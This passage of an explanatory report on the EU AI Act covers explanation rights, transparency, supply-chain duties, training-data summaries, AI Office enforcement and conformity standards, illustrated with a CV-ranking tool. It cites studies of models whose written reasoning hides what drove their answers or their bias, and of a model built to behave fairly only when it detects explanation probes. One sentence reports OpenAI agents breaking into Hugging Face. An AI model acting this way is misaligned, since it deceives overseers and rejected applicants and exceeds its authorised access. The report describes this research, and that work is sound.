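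Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of listed provisions, including Articles 26 and 50 but not Article 86, so member states must decide how to penalise a deployer that refuses to explain.

The employer must give the explanation, but the provider knows more about the tool. Article 13 does not clearly require the provider to add a function for explaining individual scores if the tool lacks one. Without one, the employer may be able to explain how it used the score but not how the tool produced it.

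### Which duties already apply?

Only the Article 50 duties clearly apply today. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, a date also given in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
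| Workplace notice (Article 26(7)) | Employer | Workers and their representatives | Same dates |
| Notice about decisions (Article 26(11)) | Deployer | People subject to the system | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice of interaction with AI (Article 50(1)) | Provider | People using the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of generated content (Article 50(2)) | Provider | Anyone able to detect the marking | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
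| Other disclosures (Article 50(3) and (4)) | Deployer | People exposed to the system or content | 2 August 2026 |
| Registration (Article 49) | Provider and public-sector deployers | Mostly the public | Probably 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | Probably 2 December 2027 |

The last two dates are uncertain. Registration (Article 49) and explanation (Article 86) are probably not required until December 2027, because both articles concern high-risk systems and the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until then. But the 2026 amending regulation does not state this. It postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include neither article, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, read alone, would cover both.

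The protection for older systems also limits these rights. A private employer using a ranking tool covered by it would not owe applicants the notice under Article 26(11) or an explanation under Article 86. Data protection law has no such exception for older systems.

### The older right under data protection law

The GDPR has given people a right to information about some automated decisions since 2018. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

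A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment, and the agency objected that this would reveal trade secrets. An Austrian court found that the agency had breached the GDPR, but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the agency had already disclosed enough. CK challenged the refusal, and a Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

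The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right of access. A company that relies on them must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule denying access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

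The GDPR right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court interpreted this broadly and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. An employer may therefore be unable to avoid the GDPR by having a recruiter approve almost every recommendation from the tool.

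| | AI Act, Article 86 | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) |
|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Covered even if a human decides | Decision based solely on automated processing, as read in *SCHUFA* |
| Systems | High-risk systems in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | Any system that processes personal data |
| Who explains | Deployer | The organisation responsible for the processing, which may be the one that produced the score |
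| What they explain | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| Trade secrets | No specific rule | Authority or court weighs the interests |
| Time limit | None stated | Normally one month |

Article 86 therefore adds most when a human makes a real decision with the help of AI, because the GDPR already requires much of the explanation for fully automated decisions. The GDPR's scope here may change, since the amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would reword its rules on automated decisions.

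### What the employer and the applicant would receive

Take the earlier applicant who scored 41 when the pass mark was 60. The provider first sold this version of the tool in June 2028, so the new duties apply. The employer's instructions might include the following:

- The tool ranks applicants for office jobs and is not suitable for rejecting people automatically.
- At a pass mark of 60, it misses 47% of qualified applicants.
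- The provider has not tested it separately on people with career breaks.
- A recruiter should read a sample of the low-scoring CVs.

An employer that ignored these instructions would be in breach of Article 26(1), which requires deployers to take measures to follow them.

The applicant should receive a notice that the employer uses AI to assess applications. Her score is personal data, so she can also request it under the GDPR. Because no recruiter was involved in the rejection, she can ask for an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). A useful reply would tell her that the employer rejected her automatically because she scored below 60, that a two-year career break lowered her score, and that she would have scored 63 instead of 41 if she had held an ordinary job during those two years.

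If a recruiter had read a rejected applicant's CV and made a genuine decision, she would depend on Article 86 of the AI Act. The employer would have to explain what part the score played and the main reasons for rejecting her. It is less clear that she could insist on knowing how her score would have changed without her career break.

### Do explanations reflect how the model decides?

The Commission's *AI Act* page acknowledges that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and gives hiring as an example. This makes the right to an explanation harder to fulfil. An employer can pass on the tool's own explanation in good faith even when it is wrong.

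Tools built on language models can write reasons for their own decisions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether such reasons are reliable. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may differ, but the experiment shows that a plausible account can omit what determined the answer.

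Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem in recruitment in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). When they gave the models realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring women and Black candidates. The models could also infer a candidate's background from clues such as the college attended. Their written reasoning did not reveal the resulting bias, so a rejected man who read it would have had no sign that his sex had played a part.

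Tools that do not use language models often rely on separate software to estimate which parts of a CV influenced the score. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, make many altered copies of an input and measure how the model's output changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Their model discriminated against the real people in the data but recognised the artificial copies and treated them fairly, so the explanations looked harmless.

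The comparison suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* avoids part of this problem. If the provider changes one fact in the CV and runs the same version of the tool again, the new score shows how the tool actually behaves. But the provider can choose which fact to change. Suppose that removing the applicant's career break would raise her score to 63, a master's degree would raise it to 61, and two more years of experience would raise it to 60. Any one of these changes would have been enough for her to pass. If the employer tells her only about the master's degree, the explanation is true but gives her no reason to suspect discrimination.

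### Do explanations help people contest decisions?

An accurate explanation helps only if the person can use it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people about loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study measured opinions, so it cannot show whether explanations help people win a challenge, and direct evidence on that is scarce.

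In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a biased model. Explanations helped when the model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a proxy, a feature correlated with that characteristic. A career break can be a proxy for sex, so an applicant who is told that a career break lowered her score might not recognise possible indirect discrimination. Explanations also made participants more likely to agree with the model's biases.

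Recruiters may have similar difficulties. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to identify occupations from short biographies with AI assistance. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI did not help participants tell its correct recommendations from its mistakes. If the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, participants were more likely to accept errors that matched gender stereotypes.

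These findings are a good reason not to treat an explanation as proof that a decision was fair, but a weaker objection to Article 13, because a deployer can use figures on a system's performance without knowing how the model works. Alex John London makes a related argument about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, because they had evidence of its effects. A dermatologist can likewise decide when to order a biopsy if the instructions for skin-lesion software state how often it misses melanomas on different skin types.

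Goyal and colleagues found that participants recognised indirect bias more often and made fairer decisions when told about the model's bias and about the link between the proxy and the protected characteristic. This gives some support for telling recruiters that the ranking tool lowers scores for career breaks and that women take more of them.

General figures are less useful to someone challenging a single decision. If the applicant finds the tool's instructions in the public database, she may learn that 26% of the people it rejects are qualified. That may encourage her to complain, but she still won't know whether she is among that 26%.

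## Which company in the supply chain carries which duty?

An employer that has to explain a rejection may have bought its ranking tool from a software company, which may have built the tool on a third company's language model. In its white paper, the European Commission noted that an AI system can involve many parties, including developers, deployers, distributors, importers and service providers. It proposed assigning each duty to whichever party was "best placed" to address the risk. The duties would apply to any company offering AI products or services in the EU, wherever it was based.

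The Commission separated the question of who pays for damage from the question of who carries each duty, and the answers can differ. A clinic may be best placed to notice that skin-lesion software works badly with a new camera. If the software then misses a melanoma, the patient may still have a claim against the manufacturer, because EU product liability law makes producers liable for defective products.

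### What providers and deployers must do

Article 16 of the AI Act gives the provider of a high-risk system most of the work. Besides meeting the rules on data, records and information, the provider must:

- run a quality management system
- complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration of compliance and apply the CE mark before sale
- put its name and contact address on the system, its packaging or its documentation
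- correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not comply
- demonstrate compliance when an authority asks

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority and stop using the system.

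Deployers must also ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For example, if an employer runs Polish CVs through translation software before ranking them, the employer is responsible for any bad translations, however good the provider's training data were.

Importers and distributors have lighter duties. They mainly check that the provider has met its obligations, and they must not pass on a system they have reason to believe breaks the rules.

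### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Neither the white paper nor the 2021 proposal contained this duty.

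The deployer has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and notify the authority of the results. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier assessment by the provider, but the provider of a ranking tool cannot know, for example, that a particular city council will use it to hire teachers in a district where many applicants have foreign diplomas.

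A private employer that uses the same tool to fill office jobs will usually not have to carry out such an assessment, although the applicants face much the same risk. The duty also covers only Annex III systems, so a public hospital does not have to carry one out for the skin-lesion software.

In 2026, the European Union made the assessment easier by letting deployers refer to, or copy from, any impact assessment they have already done under data protection law. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission has published a draft template and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. The duty to do the assessment starts on 2 December 2027.

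### How a customer can become a provider

Article 25(1) takes up the white paper's concern about companies that add AI to someone else's product. A distributor, importer, deployer or any other company takes on all the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sells the ranking tool under its own brand becomes the provider, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
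2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. This means a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An employer that retrains the tool on its own hiring decisions might do this.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

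The third case could surprise many employers. A general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. But if a personnel manager uploads 300 CVs and asks it for the ten best, the employer has arguably given it a new purpose that Annex III lists. On that reading, the employer would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, even if it subscribed to the chatbot for writing emails. Employers would be wiser to buy a tool designed for recruitment or to keep the chatbot away from applications.

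### Building on a model whose data the provider has never seen

The white paper assumed that the developer of a high-risk system had chosen its training data. That is often no longer true, because the provider of a ranking tool, for example, can buy access to a general-purpose AI model that another company trained, add its own examples and sell the result.

If the provider adds the 200,000 past applications from the earlier example, at about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), it adds about 200 million tokens. If the underlying model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, the provider's own data make up less than 0.002% of the tool's training text.

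Article 10 does not make clear whether its quality standard covers the other 99.998%, and the courts have not settled the point. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", which could include the text behind the underlying model. But the provider did not select that text and usually cannot inspect it, and nobody assembled it for ranking applicants. A narrower reading that holds the provider responsible only for the data it uses itself would be workable, but would leave most of the text outside Article 10.

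The Act instead regulates the model separately. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, which can request it
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems ("downstream providers")
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training

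Downstream providers receive less information about training data than the authorities do. Annex XII entitles them to know the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated that data. Annex XI, which sets out the documentation for authorities, also covers how the developer obtained and selected the data and, where applicable, its methods for detecting biases. The provider of the ranking tool has to look for discrimination, so those methods would be useful to it, but Article 53 does not entitle it to see them.

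Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. They must still publish the summary.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too, but Commission guidance generally requires the modification to use more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than training on 200,000 applications would use.

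### The public summary of training content

The Commission published a mandatory template for the summary on 24 July 2025. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Developers state roughly how much text, image, audio and video they used and describe their sources: public datasets, licensed and other private data, websites they crawled, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data. A final part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

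For crawled websites, the template requires developers to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies may list fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the requirement's exact scope was unclear to developers from the start.

In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, Open Future welcomes the template's categories, which resemble those it had proposed, but objects that the Commission accepted broad ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future had wanted. The highest range for text is "more than 10 trillion tokens", which covers both 11 trillion and 110 trillion.

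Two summaries show how differently developers complete the same form. One is OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The other is the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its open model Apertus 1.5.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | 17 trillion tokens |
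| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | 18 named datasets, most with a link and licence |
| Websites crawled | Types only, such as legal and government resources | Crawlers used, no details |
| Data from users | Yes, including from ChatGPT and Codex | None |
| Synthetic data | Made with GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed models | Used, no details |

The Swiss summary is much more useful to someone who wants to examine the data, because anyone can open most of the datasets it names. But it leaves out details on crawling and synthetic data, and OpenAI gives more detail on the latter. The provider of a ranking tool couldn't learn from either summary whether the model was trained on many CVs, or how those texts portrayed women who took time off work.

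OpenAI's entry on crawled domains contains no domain names. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most developers that mentioned Common Crawl did not identify the version, so nobody could check which pages it contained. Some summaries were also hard to find because developers had published them away from the model's other documentation.

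The number of summaries has grown quickly. Early in the year, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that only a handful of developers had published one. AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, counted 39 summaries on 7 August and 80 by the start of December. It also listed 46 models that AIAL believed needed a summary but for which it could find none.

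AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. The summaries for two small models from the French company Pleias received A+ for both, while no summary from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness. The grades are the researchers' judgement, not a legal finding, but the A+ summaries show that the template allows developers to be specific.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about why a developer included that material. For example, the big developers do not disclose how their crawlers choose pages, and earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sources. This bias could matter more than the total number of tokens for a tool that ranks applicants in Portugal or Poland.

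### What changed in Article 25 in 2026

The original Article 25 already required a company to help whoever turned its system into a high-risk one. It had to cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access. The European Union made this duty more concrete in the 2026 amending regulation. Where relevant, the first provider must now:

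- hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- tell the new provider about known limitations and "failure modes", meaning the ways in which the system tends to go wrong
- give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

The first provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption already existed in 2024, but the new wording expressly covers cooperation as well as documents. If the terms of the general chatbot rule out high-risk uses such as ranking applicants, an employer that uses it to rank them anyway may take on a provider's duties without any right to the supplier's help.

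A supplier cannot rely on the exemption if it advertises the use that its terms forbid. Sales materials help to define a system's intended purpose, so a company that advertises its chatbot to personnel departments as a way to shortlist applicants may well be the provider of a high-risk system itself, even if its terms of use forbid this.

Article 25(4) covers the more usual case, in which a company buys a component for a system it designs as high-risk from the outset. The two companies must specify in a written agreement what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. In 2026, lawmakers added "AI model" to the list of supplies that require such an agreement. The 2024 text listed systems, tools, services, components and processes, and covered models only by implication.

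Suppliers of free and open-source components do not need an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. But a company can download an open model without contacting its developer, so it is unclear how the two would agree on anything beyond the licence.

Article 25 falls under the postponed high-risk rules, so it applies to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027. Until then, a provider preparing its tool has to rely on Article 53 and whatever it can negotiate.

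### Who can answer questions about the ranking tool's data?

In this example, one company develops the language model, a second uses it to build the ranking tool, and a third uses the tool to hire staff. The woman with the two-year career break has complained, and the authority wants to know what part the data played.

| Question | Who can answer it | What the others can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Which past applications did the tool learn from? | Tool's provider | Authorities can read the technical documentation |
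| What did the label "suitable" mean? | Tool's provider, with the 12 employers that supplied the applications | Same |
| Did the model learn from CVs and job advertisements on the web? | Model's developer | The provider is entitled to the type and origin of the data, the public to a summary |
| How did the developer check that text for bias? | Model's developer | Authorities can ask, the provider depends on the written agreement |
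| Does the finished tool mark down career breaks? | Tool's provider, by testing | The employer may find the results in the instructions |
| Does a pass mark of 60 exclude more women at this employer? | Employer | The provider only if the employer shares its results |

The fifth question matters most to the applicant. The provider can answer it without seeing any of the model's training text, by scoring the same CVs with and without a career break.

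If the tool marks down career breaks, the provider can run the same test on the underlying model before adding its 200,000 applications, to find out which of the two caused the bias. If the bias appears only after the applications are added, it probably comes from them, and the provider can correct their labels. If the model already had the bias, the provider can try to counteract it or choose another model, but it cannot clean the model's training text, which it does not control.

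Developers also often update models they offer as an online service, and test results for the old version may not hold for the new one. A provider should therefore use the written agreement to secure advance notice of updates and continued access to the version it tested. Article 25(4) leaves such details to the two companies.

### Small providers and distant suppliers

The division of duties can look unfair to the company in the middle. A recruitment start-up with ten employees must show that its tool meets the data requirements, while the developer of the underlying model, which may be thousands of times larger, knows far more about most of the data. The Act requires an agreement between the two, but the start-up has little bargaining power. A large developer can offer everyone the same standard terms, and the start-up must accept them or find another supplier. The AI Office may recommend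 template contract terms, but these are voluntary.

The simplified documentation form for smaller companies will not help a provider that lacks the information to fill it in.

Suppliers can also reasonably argue that they cannot guarantee their training text is representative for purposes they don't know about. A general-purpose model may end up in recruitment tools, exam scoring, customer service and thousands of other products. If developers had to support every possible high-risk use, they might forbid all such uses, and small companies would have fewer models to build on.

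The best-placed principle supports dividing the duties between the developer, which knows the data, and the downstream provider, which knows the purpose. It makes sense for the provider to test the tool for its intended use and for the developer to disclose what only it knows. On that view, the weak point of the Act is the gap between Annex XI, which requires the developer to document its methods for detecting bias for the authorities, and Annex XII, which does not require it to share that description with the companies that build on its model. Sharing it would take little extra work, though it might reveal trade secrets.

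### How the AI Office has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91, evaluate models under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

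Some developers seem to have waited until enforcement was close before publishing summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), for example, is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published a training summary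 or had ignored earlier informal requests. A company that does not reply can expect a second request and then a fine.

The Commission did not name the recipients. In an interview for Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, cited a press report that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Safety incidents soon took up much of the Office's attention. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson said on 11 September that the EU could withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. By late November, according to Uuk, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including the number of incidents and what the companies had changed since.

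An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, called for the Office to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. Martino Lena raises the related problem that developers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that they made these choices.

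The Commission will probably do only limited checks on the training summaries. It does not intend to audit the training content itself, according to Mondaq's *European Commission releases mandatory template for public disclosure of AI training data*, but it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. It could see without an audit that a summary names no websites. Downstream companies can also alert the Office through a reporting channel that Mätzler mentions. The provider of a ranking tool could use this channel if its supplier withholds the documentation that Article 53 requires.

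## Who checks compliance, and against what standard?

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while high-risk systems must pass a check before their providers may sell them. In its white paper, the European Commission called for an "objective, prior conformity assessment". This could involve testing, inspection or certification, including checks of the algorithms and of the data sets used in development. The Commission wanted to use existing procedures for the many products that had them and create similar ones where there were none.

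The 2020 white paper suggested that member states could designate independent organisations, which EU law calls notified bodies, to carry out compliance assessments. Systems that learn from experience might need repeated assessments. If the training data fell short, the developer would have to fix this, "for instance by re-training the system in the EU".

The AI Act keeps the check before sale, but most providers of Annex III systems carry it out themselves.

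### Three assessment routes

Article 43 determines who does the assessment.

| System | Who assesses it | Does an outsider see the training data before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as ranking job applicants | Provider | No |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | Notified body, or the provider if it has applied the relevant standards | Only if a notified body is involved |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as skin-lesion software | Whoever the product law requires, usually a notified body for medical devices | Yes, if a notified body needs it for the assessment |

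Some systems, such as a medical device that also prioritises emergency patients, qualify as high-risk by both routes. The 2026 amending regulation makes clear that the product's procedure applies to them.

#### The ranking tool: self-assessment

The provider of the CV-ranking tool follows Annex VI, which has three steps:

1. It verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. This system includes written procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data.
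2. It examines its own technical documentation and decides whether the tool meets the high-risk requirements, including those on data in Article 10.
3. It verifies that the way it designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale, match the documentation.

After an internal check under Annex VI, the provider can sign the declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. Annex VI does not prescribe any particular test of the data, and the people who built the system may also check it.

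According to Recital 125, lawmakers chose self-assessment and limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety, but systems such as recruitment tools pose different risks. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems without a new law, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

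#### Biometric systems: an outside body unless standards exist

A provider of biometric systems, such as emotion recognition software, may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. The EU has no harmonised standards yet for the requirements on data, logging or accuracy, so if the rules applied today, these providers would need a notified body.

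A public authority replaces the notified body for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. If the provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and must have a notified body carry it out at the provider's expense.

#### The skin-lesion software: one assessment under two laws

The manufacturer of the skin-lesion software applies to a notified body under the Medical Devices Regulation, and the body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. It proceeds roughly as follows:

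1. It audits the quality management system. The 2026 amendments expressly added the AI Act's requirements for this system to the assessment, and the manufacturer may build them into its existing medical one.
2. It examines the technical documentation, including the datasheet on the training data.
3. It inspects the data sets themselves as far as necessary, and runs its own tests if the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy it.
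4. It approves the software or refuses with reasons. After approval, it audits the quality management system periodically.

The Act does not list what the notified body must look for in the data. In the earlier example, the datasheet showed laboratory results for only 12% of the harmless moles. A thorough assessor would probably ask a dermatologist to review some of the other "harmless" labels. The assessor might also check whether any patients appear in both the training and the testing data, because the software could recognise their moles and score better than it should. If the test included only 40 images of very dark skin, the assessor would have good reason to ask for more.

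Notified bodies for medical devices may also assess AI if their existing notification covered certain requirements, including independence and expertise. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin. The application must specify types of technology, such as machine learning that processes images, so a body experienced in assessing hip implants will not automatically qualify to assess skin-lesion software.

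Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check by applying harmonised standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Until these exist, manufacturers appear unable to use the option in practice.

### What became of the retraining idea

The Act keeps the duty to retrain a system when a notified body rejects its training data, but drops the words "in the EU". The notified body must explain in its refusal what was wrong with the data. This rule, in point 4.6 of Annex VII, also applies to products such as the skin-lesion software.

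Dropping the location requirement makes sense. The white paper gives no technical reason for it, and a company can add images of dark skin to its training data as easily in Boston as in Berlin.

No equivalent rule applies to a provider that assesses itself. If the provider of the ranking tool finds that its data are inadequate, it cannot lawfully sign the declaration, but no outside body has to approve the tool before sale. After sale, an authority can order the provider to correct the tool, which may or may not require retraining.

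The Act also takes up the idea of repeated assessments by requiring a new one after a substantial modification, whichever route applies. For a system that keeps learning, changes do not count as substantial if the provider planned them and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. A ranking tool that adjusts to each employer's decisions could therefore change considerably without a new assessment, provided it stays within the limits its provider set beforehand.

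### Why the standards matter

An assessor needs to know what "sufficiently representative" means. As the earlier example showed, a test set can have the right proportions and still contain too few people from a small group. A standard could set a minimum number of cases for each group, or it could prescribe only how the provider must choose and justify the number. Article 12 requires traceability but does not specify whether a ranking tool's log must record each applicant's score and the software version. A logging standard could require both.

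Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Commission's revised request to the standards bodies refers to this presumption for Articles 9 to 15, whose subjects include data, records, transparency and accuracy. An authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law. A provider that does not follow the standard must prove compliance in some other way.

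#### Three years of delay

In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the standards. According to the European Parliament's timeline, they missed the first deadline of April 2025. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

According to Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up work on the standards, aiming to deliver them by the end of 2026. The measures allowed a draft to be published directly after a positive vote in the public consultation stage.

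Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has been cited in the Official Journal. It appeared in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the citation to 14 October. Information on the status of other drafts comes from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), published on 10 July.

| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
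| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission in July 2026, public consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Same as prEN 18284 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |

On 21 October, the European Parliament's timeline still listed every standard except EN 18286 as under development. In its original request for the standards, the Commission asked for rules on how providers collect and prepare data, how they find biases, including indirect ones, and how they judge whether data sets are representative, complete and correct. The logging standard was to make systems traceable throughout their lifetime.

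#### What the first standard covers

The new standard, EN 18286, helps providers show that they meet Article 17, which concerns how they organise their work. This legal effect is much narrower than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) suggests in saying that the standard "changes everything". The standard's subjects include data management, changes to AI systems, incident reports and consultation on fundamental rights, according to *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) from BSI, the British standards body.

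In EN 18286, "quality" means compliance with the AI Act, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Organisations apply the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, largely in light of their own objectives. But a manufacturer could follow EN 18286 in every detail and still have too few images of dark skin in its data. It would have a documented procedure for dealing with the problem, but its data would not be presumed to meet Article 10.

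#### Who writes the rules

CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and many of the experts who draft their standards work for companies that will have to follow them. These experts know how AI systems are built, but deciding how many errors a patient or job applicant should have to tolerate is not only a technical question. Patients' groups and trade unions may take part, though they often have less money and fewer specialists.

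The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how EU standards for AI are developed. According to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the Commission replied that it reviews each standard before citing it. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency. The Commission has also proposed replacing the EU's general standardisation law, which Adach welcomes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026).

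### Checks after sale

The Commission intended later enforcement to supplement the assessment before sale. It wanted authorities to monitor AI systems continuously and to test them where appropriate.

If national market surveillance authorities find that a system breaks the rules, they can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. They can also review a provider's claim that its system is exempt from the high-risk class.

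Providers must report serious incidents themselves, as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally no later than 15 days after learning of it. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a provider that discovers unlawful discrimination by its ranking tool may have to report it even if nobody has complained.

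#### Complaints

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. The woman rejected because of her career break could complain without first proving that the tool discriminated against her. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not give her a right to a decision or to compensation. Data protection law, by contrast, entitles her to learn the outcome of a complaint and to go to court if the authority does not deal with it.

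If the developer of the language model also built the ranking tool, the AI Office is normally responsible for checking compliance. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. It may refuse, but it has to give reasons.

#### Fines

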